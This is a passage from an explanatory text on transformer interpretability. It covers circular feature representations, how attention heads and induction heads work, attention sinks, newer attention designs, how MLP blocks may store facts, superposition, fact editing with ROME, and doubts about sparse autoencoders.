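The counterexamples refute the strong version. The weak version is certainly true of many features, but Lee and colleagues doubt that it counts as a hypothesis, since hardly any result could disprove it. They want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data each time. This is sensible because evidence from one case often doesn't apply to another. For example, the best-known mathematical arguments for linear directions apply only to the last layer, while researchers do much of their probing and steering in the middle layers.

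### Circles of days and months

Some features do not fit on a line. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which keeps Sunday next to Monday. A line from Monday to Sunday would put those two days furthest apart.

Analogy arithmetic fails when the days of the week lie on a perfect circle, because moving forward a day is a rotation, which adding a fixed vector can't reproduce. If Monday is at 0° and each day is 51.4° further round, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. Adding Tuesday − Monday to Thursday gives a vector at 136°. The closest day is Thursday, at 154°, and if the words in the question are excluded, the answer is Wednesday, at 103°, instead of Friday.

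One defence of linear representations is that the circle lies in a plane, so a probe with two outputs can still find it. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, also suggest that the circle is less continuous than it looks. When they moved an early-layer activation of Llama-3.1-8B steadily around it, the output changed little near each day and rapidly in between, as if the model had seven separate states.

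They also looked for anything that might fill the gaps between days. Clock times moved a day's vector by at most 6.3° around the circle, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Steering around the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, while steering along a direction outside the circle changed it by one or two hours. When a text was uncertain about the day, the activation mostly moved inwards or outwards along one day's direction, not towards a neighbouring day. Seven directions of varying strength may describe this feature better than a smooth circle.

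A model can also arrange concepts in a circle without calculating by going around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how the same Llama model answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the mechanism it uses for ordinary numbers, and later layers convert 14 to February. The model represents those numbers with features that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, rather than as simple directions.

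## Attention as queries, keys and values

Attention blocks update each token's vector using the surrounding text. *Attention in transformers, step-by-step* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) explains the computation with the sentence "A fluffy blue creature roamed the verdant forest" and an imaginary attention head that passes information from adjectives to the nouns they describe.

### One attention head, step by step

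For the token "creature", a head in GPT-3 does the following:

1. It multiplies the vector for "creature" by a query matrix to get a query of 128 numbers. The lesson pictures the query as a question about whether any adjectives come earlier.
2. It multiplies the vector at every position by a key matrix to get a key of 128 numbers for each token.
3. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides the result by √128.
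4. It replaces the scores of all tokens after "creature" with −∞. This step is the causal mask.
5. It applies softmax, which turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
6. It multiplies the vector at every position by a value matrix, then adds up the resulting values in proportion to the weights.
7. It adds this sum to the residual stream at "creature".

The head does the same at every other position, and all the weights together form a grid, the attention pattern. Suppose the scaled scores for "creature" are 2, 1 and 0, and that each value has only two numbers. Leaving out the opening "A", the calculation is:

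| Token | Scaled score | e^score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fluffy | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (3, 0) | (2.00, 0) |
| blue | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.98) |
| creature | 0 | 1 | 0.090 | (1, 1) | (0.09, 0.09) |
| roamed | −∞ (masked) | 0 | 0 | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |

The head adds (2.09, 1.07) to the vector for "creature".

The head has to apply the mask before softmax. If "roamed" had a score of 5 and the head deleted its weight only after softmax, the other three weights would add up to 0.07 instead of 1. The mask is needed because the model learns to predict the next token at every position at once, and without it the position of "creature" could copy the answer from "roamed". Sanderson and Sun consider the mask less relevant when the model runs as a chatbot, but it has a practical benefit there too. Since earlier vectors never depend on later tokens,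 the program can store their keys and values and reuse them for each new token.

According to the lesson, the division by √128 is for numerical stability. If the entries of the query and key are independent with a standard deviation of 1, their dot product has a standard deviation of √128, or about 11.3. Without the division, the scores in the example would be 22.6, 11.3 and 0, and "fluffy" would get a weight of 0.99999. Softmax is almost flat at such extremes, so training would hardly change the query and key matrices.

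Two conventions in the lesson could confuse someone who goes on to read papers. Sanderson and Sun draw the weights for each query as a column, while most papers and code use a row. They also write that "fluffy" attends to "creature" when the key of "fluffy" matches the query of "creature". Researchers instead say that the token with the query attends to the token with the key, so "creature" attends to "fluffy".

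### Counting the parameters

The lesson counts four matrices per head, because it splits the value matrix into two. Each has 128 × 12,288 entries.

| Part of GPT-3 | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 128 × 12,288 | 1,572,864 |
| One head | 4 matrices | 6,291,456 |
| One attention block | 96 heads | 603,979,776 |
| All attention blocks | 96 layers | 57,982,058,496 |

The total of about 58 billion is a third of the model's 175 billion parameters. Most of the rest are in the MLP blocks.

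A value must have 12,288 numbers so that the head can add it to the residual stream. A single matrix for this would be square, with 150,994,944 entries, and GPT-3's 9,216 heads would then need about 1.4 trillion parameters, eight times as many as the whole model has. GPT-3 instead uses one matrix to reduce the vector to 128 numbers and another to expand the result to 12,288. Together they have 1/48 as many entries as the square matrix. The combined map is therefore low-rank, and each head can move only 128 dimensions of information.

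Sanderson and Sun call the two matrices "value down" and "value up", and warn that these names are not standard. Papers usually use "value matrix" for only the first and combine the second matrices of all the heads into one large output matrix.

### Induction heads

Sanderson and Sun call the example of adjectives and nouns "made up" and say that the behaviour of real heads is much harder to interpret, but viewers may still expect each head to have a neat grammatical function. Researchers have identified the functions of some real heads, and the best known of these involve repetition more than grammar.

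*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) studies attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a text and "Mrs" appears again, an induction head makes "D", the first token of "Dursley", more likely. This takes two heads in different layers, whereas the lesson's example needs only one layer. First, a previous-token head adds to the vector at "D" the information that the token before it was "Mrs". The induction head, in a later layer, can then use this information to produce a key at "D" that matches the query from the new "Mrs", and the value from "D" raises the score for "D" as the next token.

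Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads with a test on repeated sequences of random tokens, rather than by their appearance. When a token recurs, an induction head must attend to the token that followed it last time and make the model more likely to predict that token. Random sequences have no grammar or meaning, so a head cannot pass by memorising common phrases.

They then tested how much these heads contribute to in-context learning, which they measured as the improvement in a model's predictions between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Early in training, just as induction heads formed, this improvement rose abruptly in models with two or more layers, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 (in natural-logarithm units of loss). One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor this abrupt rise. When they changed the design so that each key also included part of the previous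 token's key, one-layer models improved as well, as the theory predicts. In small models without MLP blocks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

Induction heads can also make predictions worse. After they formed, one model got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" in *Harry Potter*, because it predicted another "Dursley" after "Mrs".

The evidence for large models is weaker, since Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from them and relied mainly on correlations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but still works by matching repeated sequences. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time the mechanism took to form in a simplified transformer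 grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadrupled the time.

### Heads that move names

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. They found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads produce most of this behavior. Some detect that "John" appears twice, and S-inhibition heads use this information to steer attention away from "John". Name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

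The name movers did attend strongly to the correct name, with an average weight of 0.59, but Wang and colleagues treated this only as a hypothesis about what the heads do. They tested it in several ways:

- **Path patching.** They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution from a sentence with three unrelated names. For the name movers, this sharply reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John".
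- **Copying.** They passed the vectors of many names through each head's value matrices, as if the head had attended only to that name. The same name was among the top five predictions over 95 per cent of the time for name movers, and less than 20 per cent for an average head.
- **Knockouts.** They replaced the outputs of all the name movers with averages from other sentences. The preference for "Mary" fell by only 5 per cent, because "backup" heads took over.

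The knockout result is a useful warning. Removing a component may have little effect even if the model normally relies on it.

Their explanation is good but incomplete. The 26 heads alone reproduced 87 per cent of the model's preference for the correct name. But removing some groups of heads affected this reduced model very differently from the full one, with a gap of up to 87 per cent of the original preference. The researchers also did not study the MLP blocks in detail.

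The explanation correctly predicted a weakness. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" should make it choose wrongly more often. Adding "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7 to 23 per cent, while with an extra mention of "John" the share was 0.4 per cent.

Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if "Mary" scored higher than "John", which happened in 99.3 per cent of their original sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small was right only 79.7 per cent of the time, perhaps because its test sentences were different or its scoring was stricter.

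### Whether attention is an explanation

Before most researchers had turned to transformers, some already disputed that attention patterns show which words mattered. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word and then combine the results with a single attention layer. They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output after deleting the word. For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the gradient was only 0.37, where 1 would mean the same ranking, compared with 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately.

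Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that would give the same prediction. In one negative review, the network attended mostly to "waste". They moved the attention to "was", and the network still scored the review 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). If both patterns lead to the same score, showing someone the first one does not establish that "waste" was responsible.

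Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each review, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention. They succeeded, but the attention patterns were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. They also found that some of the datasets were poor tests of whether attention explains predictions, because fixing all the weights to be equal hardly reduced accuracy.

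Their most informative test used the attention weights to guide a simpler network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, the simpler network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from the imitating network. The original weights therefore contain information about which words are useful.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which describes how the network reached its answer. They accept that the alternative patterns should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the one faithful explanation. Jain and Wallace's warning therefore still applies when someone wants to know whether a model relied on a particular piece of information, because that requires a faithful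 explanation.

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, asked instead whether attention maps help people decide how much to trust a model. They concluded that the maps do not work as explanations, even on tasks where the attention weights correlate well with other measures of importance. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) says the debate is unlikely to be settled soon.

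### Attention sinks

In transformers, much of the attention goes to the first token, which is usually a marker for the beginning of the text and has little or no meaning. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues measured this in Llama 3.1, a family of open models from Meta, in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025). In the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, 78 per cent of the heads gave the first token at least 0.8 of their attention on average. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 46 per cent did.

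Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the first token as a place to put this unused attention. It suits the role because every later token can attend to it, while the causal mask lets it attend only to itself, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out.

The effect of attending to a token also depends on the length of its value vector. If a head gives the first token a weight of 0.8 and its value has length 0.1, the contribution has length 0.08. A token with a weight of 0.2 and a value of length 5 contributes 1, more than twelve times as much. Barbero and colleagues found a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. The marker's value is very small, so the head contributes almost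 nothing when it gives the marker a large weight.

A sink can still be important to the model as a whole. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks stop information from spreading too widely between tokens. When they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma, the change affected the other tokens much more if they had removed the start marker. In small models trained with the marker always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

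The need for attention weights to add up to 1 may not be the only cause of attention sinks. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar effect in Mamba models, which carry information forward in a running state and do not use softmax attention. Some researchers also think that sinks carry information about the whole input, according to *BOS Summary* (2026).

### Mixing across layers

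Each layer of a transformer adds information from other positions to the vector at a position, so after the first layer that vector no longer describes only the token there. Jain and Wallace suspected a similar problem in their recurrent networks, where the vector for each word could contain information from the whole text.

In the indirect-object study, for example, the S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", but the most important information they pass on is the position of the first. Heads in earlier layers have already copied that position into the vector at the second "John", so the S-inhibition heads get it without attending to the first. A picture of their attention would therefore mislead readers about which "John" the information describes.

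Suppose token B attends to token A with a weight of 0.5 in one layer, and token C attends to B with a weight of 0.9 in the next. C can then receive information from A through B, with a combined weight of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, even if C doesn't attend to A directly. Barbero and colleagues add up such products over all routes to get an upper limit on one token's influence on another. The sum is only a limit because the actual influence also depends on the value matrices and MLP blocks.

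An attention pattern is useful for guessing what a head does, and visualizers make this easy. But to find out whether the model relied on a token, a researcher has to change something, such as the token or the head's output, and measure the effect on the answer.

### What has changed since GPT-3

Most changes to attention since GPT-3 reduce the memory or computation that long texts require. GPT-3 stores a key and a value, each with 128 numbers, for every token in each of its 9,216 heads. That is 2,359,296 numbers per token, or about 4.7 megabytes at two bytes per number. A text of 100,000 tokens would need 472 gigabytes, though GPT-3 could handle at most 2,048 tokens.

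Raschka, in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, counted the designs in a gallery of 101 language models. Some models combine several designs and appear in more than one row:

| Design | Difference from the lesson | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Classic multi-head attention | None | 3 |
| Grouped-query attention and close relatives | Several heads share keys and values | 65 |
| Latent attention | The model stores compressed keys and values | 24 |
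| Sliding-window and full attention | Some layers see only nearby tokens | 27 |
| Linear-style layers with ordinary attention | Some layers keep a summary of fixed size | 15 |

In grouped-query attention, each head has its own queries, but groups of heads share keys and values. If GPT-3 used groups of eight heads, the stored data would shrink to an eighth of its size. Each block would need 96 query matrices, 96 "value up" matrices, 12 key matrices and 12 "value down" matrices, which would reduce its attention parameters from 604 million to about 340 million.

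GPT-3 adds information about a token's position to its embedding, which the lesson mentions without explaining. Most newer models instead use rotary positions, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on where the token is. Suppose the angle is 10° per position, and a query and a key point in the same direction before rotation. They end up 20° apart at positions 5 and 3, and also at positions 105 and 103, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens and not on where they are in the text.

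Sparse attention calculates full weights for only some earlier tokens, which the model selects by a fixed rule or a quick preliminary search. This saves computation but can miss a relevant token. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that a single layer of sparse attention is less capable than a layer of full attention on at least one task, finding pairs of numbers with a given sum.

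Linear attention makes a more fundamental change. In its simplest form, it removes softmax, so the output for a query q is the sum of each value multiplied by its key's dot product with q. The order of the calculation can then change:

Σ vⱼ(kⱼ · q) = (Σ vⱼkⱼᵀ) q

The sum in brackets does not depend on the query, so the model can update it after each token and discard the individual keys and values. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, the sum is always a matrix of 16,384 numbers, however long the text is, which is as many as ordinary attention stores for 64 tokens. But different tokens overlap in this matrix, so the model cannot always recover an individual token exactly.

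This weakness has mattered in practice. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* describes a team that returned to regular attention because linear attention was inaccurate on reasoning tasks and long conversations. Other developers have since combined the two. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed major model releases and counted those that used either this kind of hybrid or a mix of local and full attention. It found none among 6 releases from 2022–23, 9 among 25 from 2024–25 and 17 among 27 from 2026.

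Tan and colleagues also examined 11 leading open-weight models from September 2026, and all of them can still look up individual earlier tokens with queries and keys. K2-Horizon uses grouped-query attention throughout and is close to what the lesson describes. Kimi K3 has three linear-style layers for every layer of latent attention. The linear-style layers also use queries, keys and values and add their output to the residual stream, but they do not calculate a softmax attention pattern. The lesson's grid therefore describes only about a quarter of Kimi K3's layers.

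## How MLP blocks might store facts

In each layer of GPT-3, an MLP block follows the attention block. *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) explains what an MLP block computes by designing one that stores a single fact, that Michael Jordan plays basketball.

### The Michael Jordan neuron

At each token position, an MLP block multiplies the vector by a large matrix, adds a bias to each entry, and applies a ReLU. The resulting values are the block's neurons. The block then multiplies them by another matrix, adds another bias, and adds the result to the residual stream.

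The lesson assumes that the residual stream has nearly perpendicular directions for the first name Michael, the surname Jordan and basketball. It also assumes that an earlier attention block has copied "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", so that the vector there has a dot product of 1 with each of the two name directions. Suppose one row of the first matrix equals Michael + Jordan, and the bias for that row is −1:

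| Name in the text | Dot product with the row | After the bias | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alexis Jordan | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither name | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The block scales each neuron's column in the second matrix by the neuron's value, then adds up the results. If this neuron's column is the basketball direction, the block adds "basketball" to the vector for Michael Jordan and nothing to the vector for Michael Phelps. The column could also include directions for the Chicago Bulls and the number 23, so one neuron can supply many facts about one person.

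The ReLU is essential here. For any weighted sum plus a bias, the values for "Michael Jordan" and "neither name" must add up to the same total as the values for the two half-matches. In the table, 1 + (−1) = 0 + 0 before the ReLU. After the ReLU, the totals are 1 and 0, so a weighted sum plus a bias could not produce these values on its own.

The numbers in the example leave no margin for error. If the vector for Michael Phelps had a dot product of 1.2 with the row, the neuron would output 0.2 and add a small amount of the basketball direction. A bias of −1.5 would prevent this, and doubling the length of the column would restore the full effect for Michael Jordan.

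GPT-3 uses GELU, a smoother version of ReLU, which would give about 0.84 for Michael Jordan and −0.16 for someone with neither name. Most newer models use a gated function called SwiGLU, which multiplies one weighted sum by a smoothed version of another (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*). A gated neuron could detect Michael with one sum and Jordan with the other. Without a bias term, its value would be about 0.73 for Michael Jordan and 0 for someone with only one of the names.

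GPT-3 has 49,152 neurons in each MLP block, four times the 12,288 dimensions of its residual stream. The parameter count follows directly:

one matrix: 12,288 × 49,152 = 603,979,776  
one MLP block: 2 matrices = 1,207,959,552  
all MLP blocks: 96 layers = 115,964,116,992

The total is about 116 billion of the model's 175 billion parameters. The biases add only about 6 million.

### Superposition

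Sanderson and Sun point out that "individual neurons very rarely represent a single clean feature", and they do not present the tidy neuron as a finding about real models. They add that features may instead be in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space with n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, so the extra features need directions that are close to perpendicular, and each feature interferes slightly with the others. Superposition would also explain polysemantic neurons, since a neuron would help represent many features.

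In the Stanford slides *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, Işık uses the same basketball example and motivates superposition by asking what happens if the block cannot have a row for every question.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. The simplest case has two features, x₁ and x₂, and one number to store them in. The network can store h = x₁ − x₂ and recover the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h):

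| x₁ | x₂ | Stored number | Recovered features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 and 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

This scheme works perfectly unless both features are active. If each is active for 1 input in 100, independently of the other, both are active for only 1 in 10,000. If both are active most of the time, the network does better by storing the more important feature and ignoring the other. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is usually inactive.

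Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse enough, it kept all five and spaced them like the corners of a pentagon. Then a feature with the value 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 for each of its neighbours and −0.81 for each of the two features further away. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias removes the 0.31 readings. Without the ReLU, the network never used superposition, however sparse the features were.

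The toy networks could also compute a simple function, the absolute value, on features in superposition. But Elhage and colleagues chose the features and made them sparse, and they say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Sparsity does favor superposition in a language model too, because most texts mention very few of the people, places and events that the model could store facts about.

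### Ten thousand vectors in 100 dimensions

The video version of the lesson tried to show how much room superposition offers. Sanderson generated 10,000 random 100-dimensional vectors and ran a program that nudged them towards perpendicular. The final plot seemed to show every pair between 89° and 91° apart.

The written lesson now includes a correction explaining that the code was wrong. The program's cost function barely penalised dot products near 1 or −1, so some pairs of vectors ended up with those values, which were easy to miss at the edges of the plot. The correction also credits a viewer, Nick Yoder, with further calculations of how many vectors can fit.

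The result in the video is mathematically impossible, as the Welch bound from 1974 shows. Make a table of the cosines between all 10,000 vectors, each of length one, with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns:

1. Every entry on the diagonal is 1, because it compares a vector with itself. The eigenvalues of the table therefore add up to 10,000.
2. The vectors have only 100 dimensions, so at most 100 eigenvalues are non-zero.
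3. The squares of all the entries add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues. That total is smallest when 100 eigenvalues are all equal to 100, which gives 100 × 100² = 1,000,000.
4. The diagonal accounts for only 10,000 of this. The other 99,990,000 entries must supply at least 990,000, so their average square is at least 0.0099.

At least one pair must therefore have a cosine of at least √0.0099 ≈ 0.0995 in absolute value, so the angle between them is at most 84.3° or at least 95.7°. For all the angles to be between 89° and 91°, every cosine would have to be below 0.0175 in absolute value.

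The program could barely reduce the average overlap from its random starting point. The average squared cosine between random vectors in 100 dimensions is 0.01, and no arrangement can get it below 0.0099. The program could only concentrate the overlap in fewer pairs. For example, 100 copies of each of 100 perpendicular vectors would put 99 per cent of the pairs at exactly 90° and the rest at 0°. A plot of these angles could look like a success, even though the vectors point in only 100 different directions.

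The lesson is still right that, for a fixed range of angles, the number of vectors that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The growth starts slowly when the range is narrow. The Welch bound gives the upper limits in this table. The lower limit comes from adding vectors one at a time. In 12,288 dimensions, each vector rules out less than one part in 10²¹ of the possible directions for the next.

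| Dimensions | Allowed angles | Vectors that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89° to 91° | At most 103 |
| 100 | 85° to 95° | At most 412 |
| 12,288 (GPT-3) | 85° to 95° | More than 10²¹ |

Yoder's own estimate for the last row was well over 40 billion, and probably more than 10¹⁷. *How much superposition is there* similarly uses random vectors to show that there is less interference among ten trillion concepts in 8,192 dimensions than among 100,000 concepts in the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2.

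A model could have directions for billions of features, but only a small fraction of them could be active at any moment without interfering too much with one another. The interference from k active features with random directions in n dimensions is typically about √(k/n). In GPT-3's residual stream, 100 active features would disturb the reading of another by about 0.09, which is tolerable, but 5,000 would disturb it by about 0.64.

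### Neurons as keys and values

The lesson's description of rows and columns closely resembles an earlier one by Geva, Schuster and colleagues. Their 2020 paper, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, calls each row of the first matrix a key and the matching column of the second a value. Feed-forward layer is another name for an MLP block, and these keys and values are separate from those in attention. Each key detects a pattern in the text, and its value changes the prediction.

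They tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most and asked a graduate student to look for patterns. The student found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television programmes. The patterns were mostly about wording in layers 1 to 9 and about meaning in later layers.

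The values fit the theory less well. In the later layers, a value's highest-ranked token matched the next word of its key's top example up to 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.0004 per cent by chance. The connection is therefore real, but it is absent for most neurons. In the first ten layers, there was almost no match. Geva and colleagues suggest that the early layers may represent tokens differently from the output, which would make the comparison unsuitable for those layers.

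Their other results support the lesson's caveat. The keys averaged 3.6 patterns each, and a typical text activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value. The lesson's arithmetic is right, but a real block's output usually combines the contributions of hundreds of neurons.

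### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts with a method called causal tracing. Given the text "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL should predict "Seattle". The method runs the model three times:

1. It runs the model normally and saves all the activations.
2. It adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
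3. It repeats the noisy run but restores one saved activation, and measures how much of the lost probability returns.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when they process its last token, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the text.

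They then tested the idea by changing facts. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the whole list of neuron values for "Space Needle" as a key k. It searches for an output v that would make the model answer "Paris", then changes the block's second matrix W so that k produces v. A simplified version of the formula is

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v. The output stays the same for any list of neuron values perpendicular to k, and for other lists it changes in proportion to their overlap with k. The full method also uses statistics from Wikipedia text to limit these side effects. The key in ROME is a pattern across many neurons, which fits superposition better than the lesson's single neuron does.

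On a standard set of 10,000 questions, ROME raised the share of intended answers from 22.2 to 99.8 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6 per cent, so getting the model to give a new answer is not strong evidence that the old answer was stored where the edit was made.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing works best in the layers where causal tracing locates a fact, as it should if editing works by replacing a stored fact. They used 652 facts that the model GPT-J recalled correctly. In layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME in this model, success was slightly lower for facts with stronger tracing effects, with a correlation of −0.13. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised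 this to 94.8 per cent.

They also designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible. The edit had to restore the correct answer from a noisy input. Success on this task did depend on the tracing results, but always editing the same early-to-middle layer still worked better than using those results to choose a layer.

A plausible explanation is that each block adds its output to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh a fact stored in another. If a block in layer 17 adds "Seattle" with a strength of 1, an edit in layer 6 can add "Paris" with a strength of 3 and change the answer without altering layer 17. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can influence an answer, but doesn't show that the original answer was stored there. Causal tracing may also be finding where information passes through the model, which can differ from where the weights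 store it. This matters for removing knowledge from a model, because the old fact may remain in the weights after the model stops stating it.

### Google DeepMind's negative result

The lesson takes its example from *Fact Finding*, a series of posts that Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2023. Sanderson and Sun say that the team had "interesting partial results" but that a full explanation was still missing. The team itself considered that it had failed in its goal of explaining how MLP neurons look up a fact in superposition.

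The team studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model, names the sport of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. The results broadly matched the lesson. The first two attention layers combine the parts of a name at its last token. Five MLP blocks, in layers 2 to 6, then look up the athlete, after which a linear probe can read the sport from the residual stream. Later attention heads copy the sport to the end of the text. For two-token names, the lookup still worked without the attention blocks from layer 2 onwards.

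Those five MLP blocks did not work the way the lesson describes. If individual neurons combined the names in a single step, a neuron's input for Michael Jordan could be calculated from its inputs for names such as Keith Jordan and Michael Smith, just as the values before the ReLU add up in the basketball example. Google DeepMind found that the inputs of important neurons could not be calculated this way. Earlier neurons must have partly combined the names, so the lookup takes several layers. A single neuron could also affect more than one sport, since one that favoured baseball also counted against football.

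The team then considered whether the early blocks turn each name into an arbitrary code, which later blocks look up. If so, a probe for the sport should do no better than chance until the lookup begins. But its accuracy rose steadily through the layers that were supposed to produce the code, so the strict version of this idea is false too.

After six or seven months of full-time work, the team recommended treating these layers as a lookup table and studying how the model uses their output. There may be no simpler explanation. Nothing about the name "Tim Duncan" indicates basketball, so the model has to memorise the pair, and nothing in training favours doing so in a way that people can follow. A tidier mechanism could still exist, since the team studied only one kind of fact in one model, and 1,500 facts are few for blocks with about 50,000 neurons in total. But this was a serious attempt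 to explain almost exactly the example the lesson uses.

Other work makes it seem even less likely that each fact is stored in one place. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that models complete sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" by adding up the contributions of several independent mechanisms. For instance, if one mechanism raises the scores of countries in general and another raises the scores of everything Italian, "Italy" is the only answer raised by both.

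*Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) instead constructs MLPs by hand and proves that they return the right output for every stored fact. The method works with realistic embeddings, and the number of parameters it needs grows with the number of facts at the lowest rate that information theory allows. An MLP can therefore store facts efficiently, but trained models may organise their facts quite differently.

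### Sparse autoencoders

The lesson ends by recommending sparse autoencoders to viewers who want to learn more, describing them as a tool for finding "what the true features are". The sparse autoencoders that Gorton applied to InceptionV1 are an example. Each is a small network with much the same form as an MLP block:

feature values = ReLU(activation × encoder matrix + bias)  
reconstruction = feature values × decoder matrix + bias

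The list of features is usually much longer than the activation vector. Training rewards the autoencoder for an accurate reconstruction and penalises it for using many features at once. Researchers hope that, if the original features are sparse and in superposition, each row of the decoder matrix will match one of them.

Whether they find the true features is doubtful. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial data from known features, so that they could check the answer. Three of the four designs they tested recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of these features, even though they explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the data. On real activations, they compared trained autoencoders with versions in which the feature directions or the activation patterns were fixed at random:

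| Test | Trained autoencoder | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| How well people's language can describe the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting properties of a text from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's behaviour selectively | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A readable label on a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. The features an autoencoder finds also depend on chance. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that retraining an autoencoder from a different random start reproduced only about 30 per cent of its features. The review also lists practical tasks where simpler methods work better, such as detecting a property with logistic regression and steering a model with prompts.

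On some tests, the original MLP neurons do nearly as well as sparse autoencoders trained on the same MLP outputs. Ye and colleagues compared the two at predicting properties of a text, using a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoder scored 0.879 and the neurons 0.876. A model with random weights scored 0.837, so the test barely distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one.

These findings don't disprove superposition, because a network could have many features in superposition that current autoencoders fail to recover. But the findings do mean that Sanderson and Sun's recommendation, which was reasonable in 2024, now needs a warning.

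### Attribution graphs

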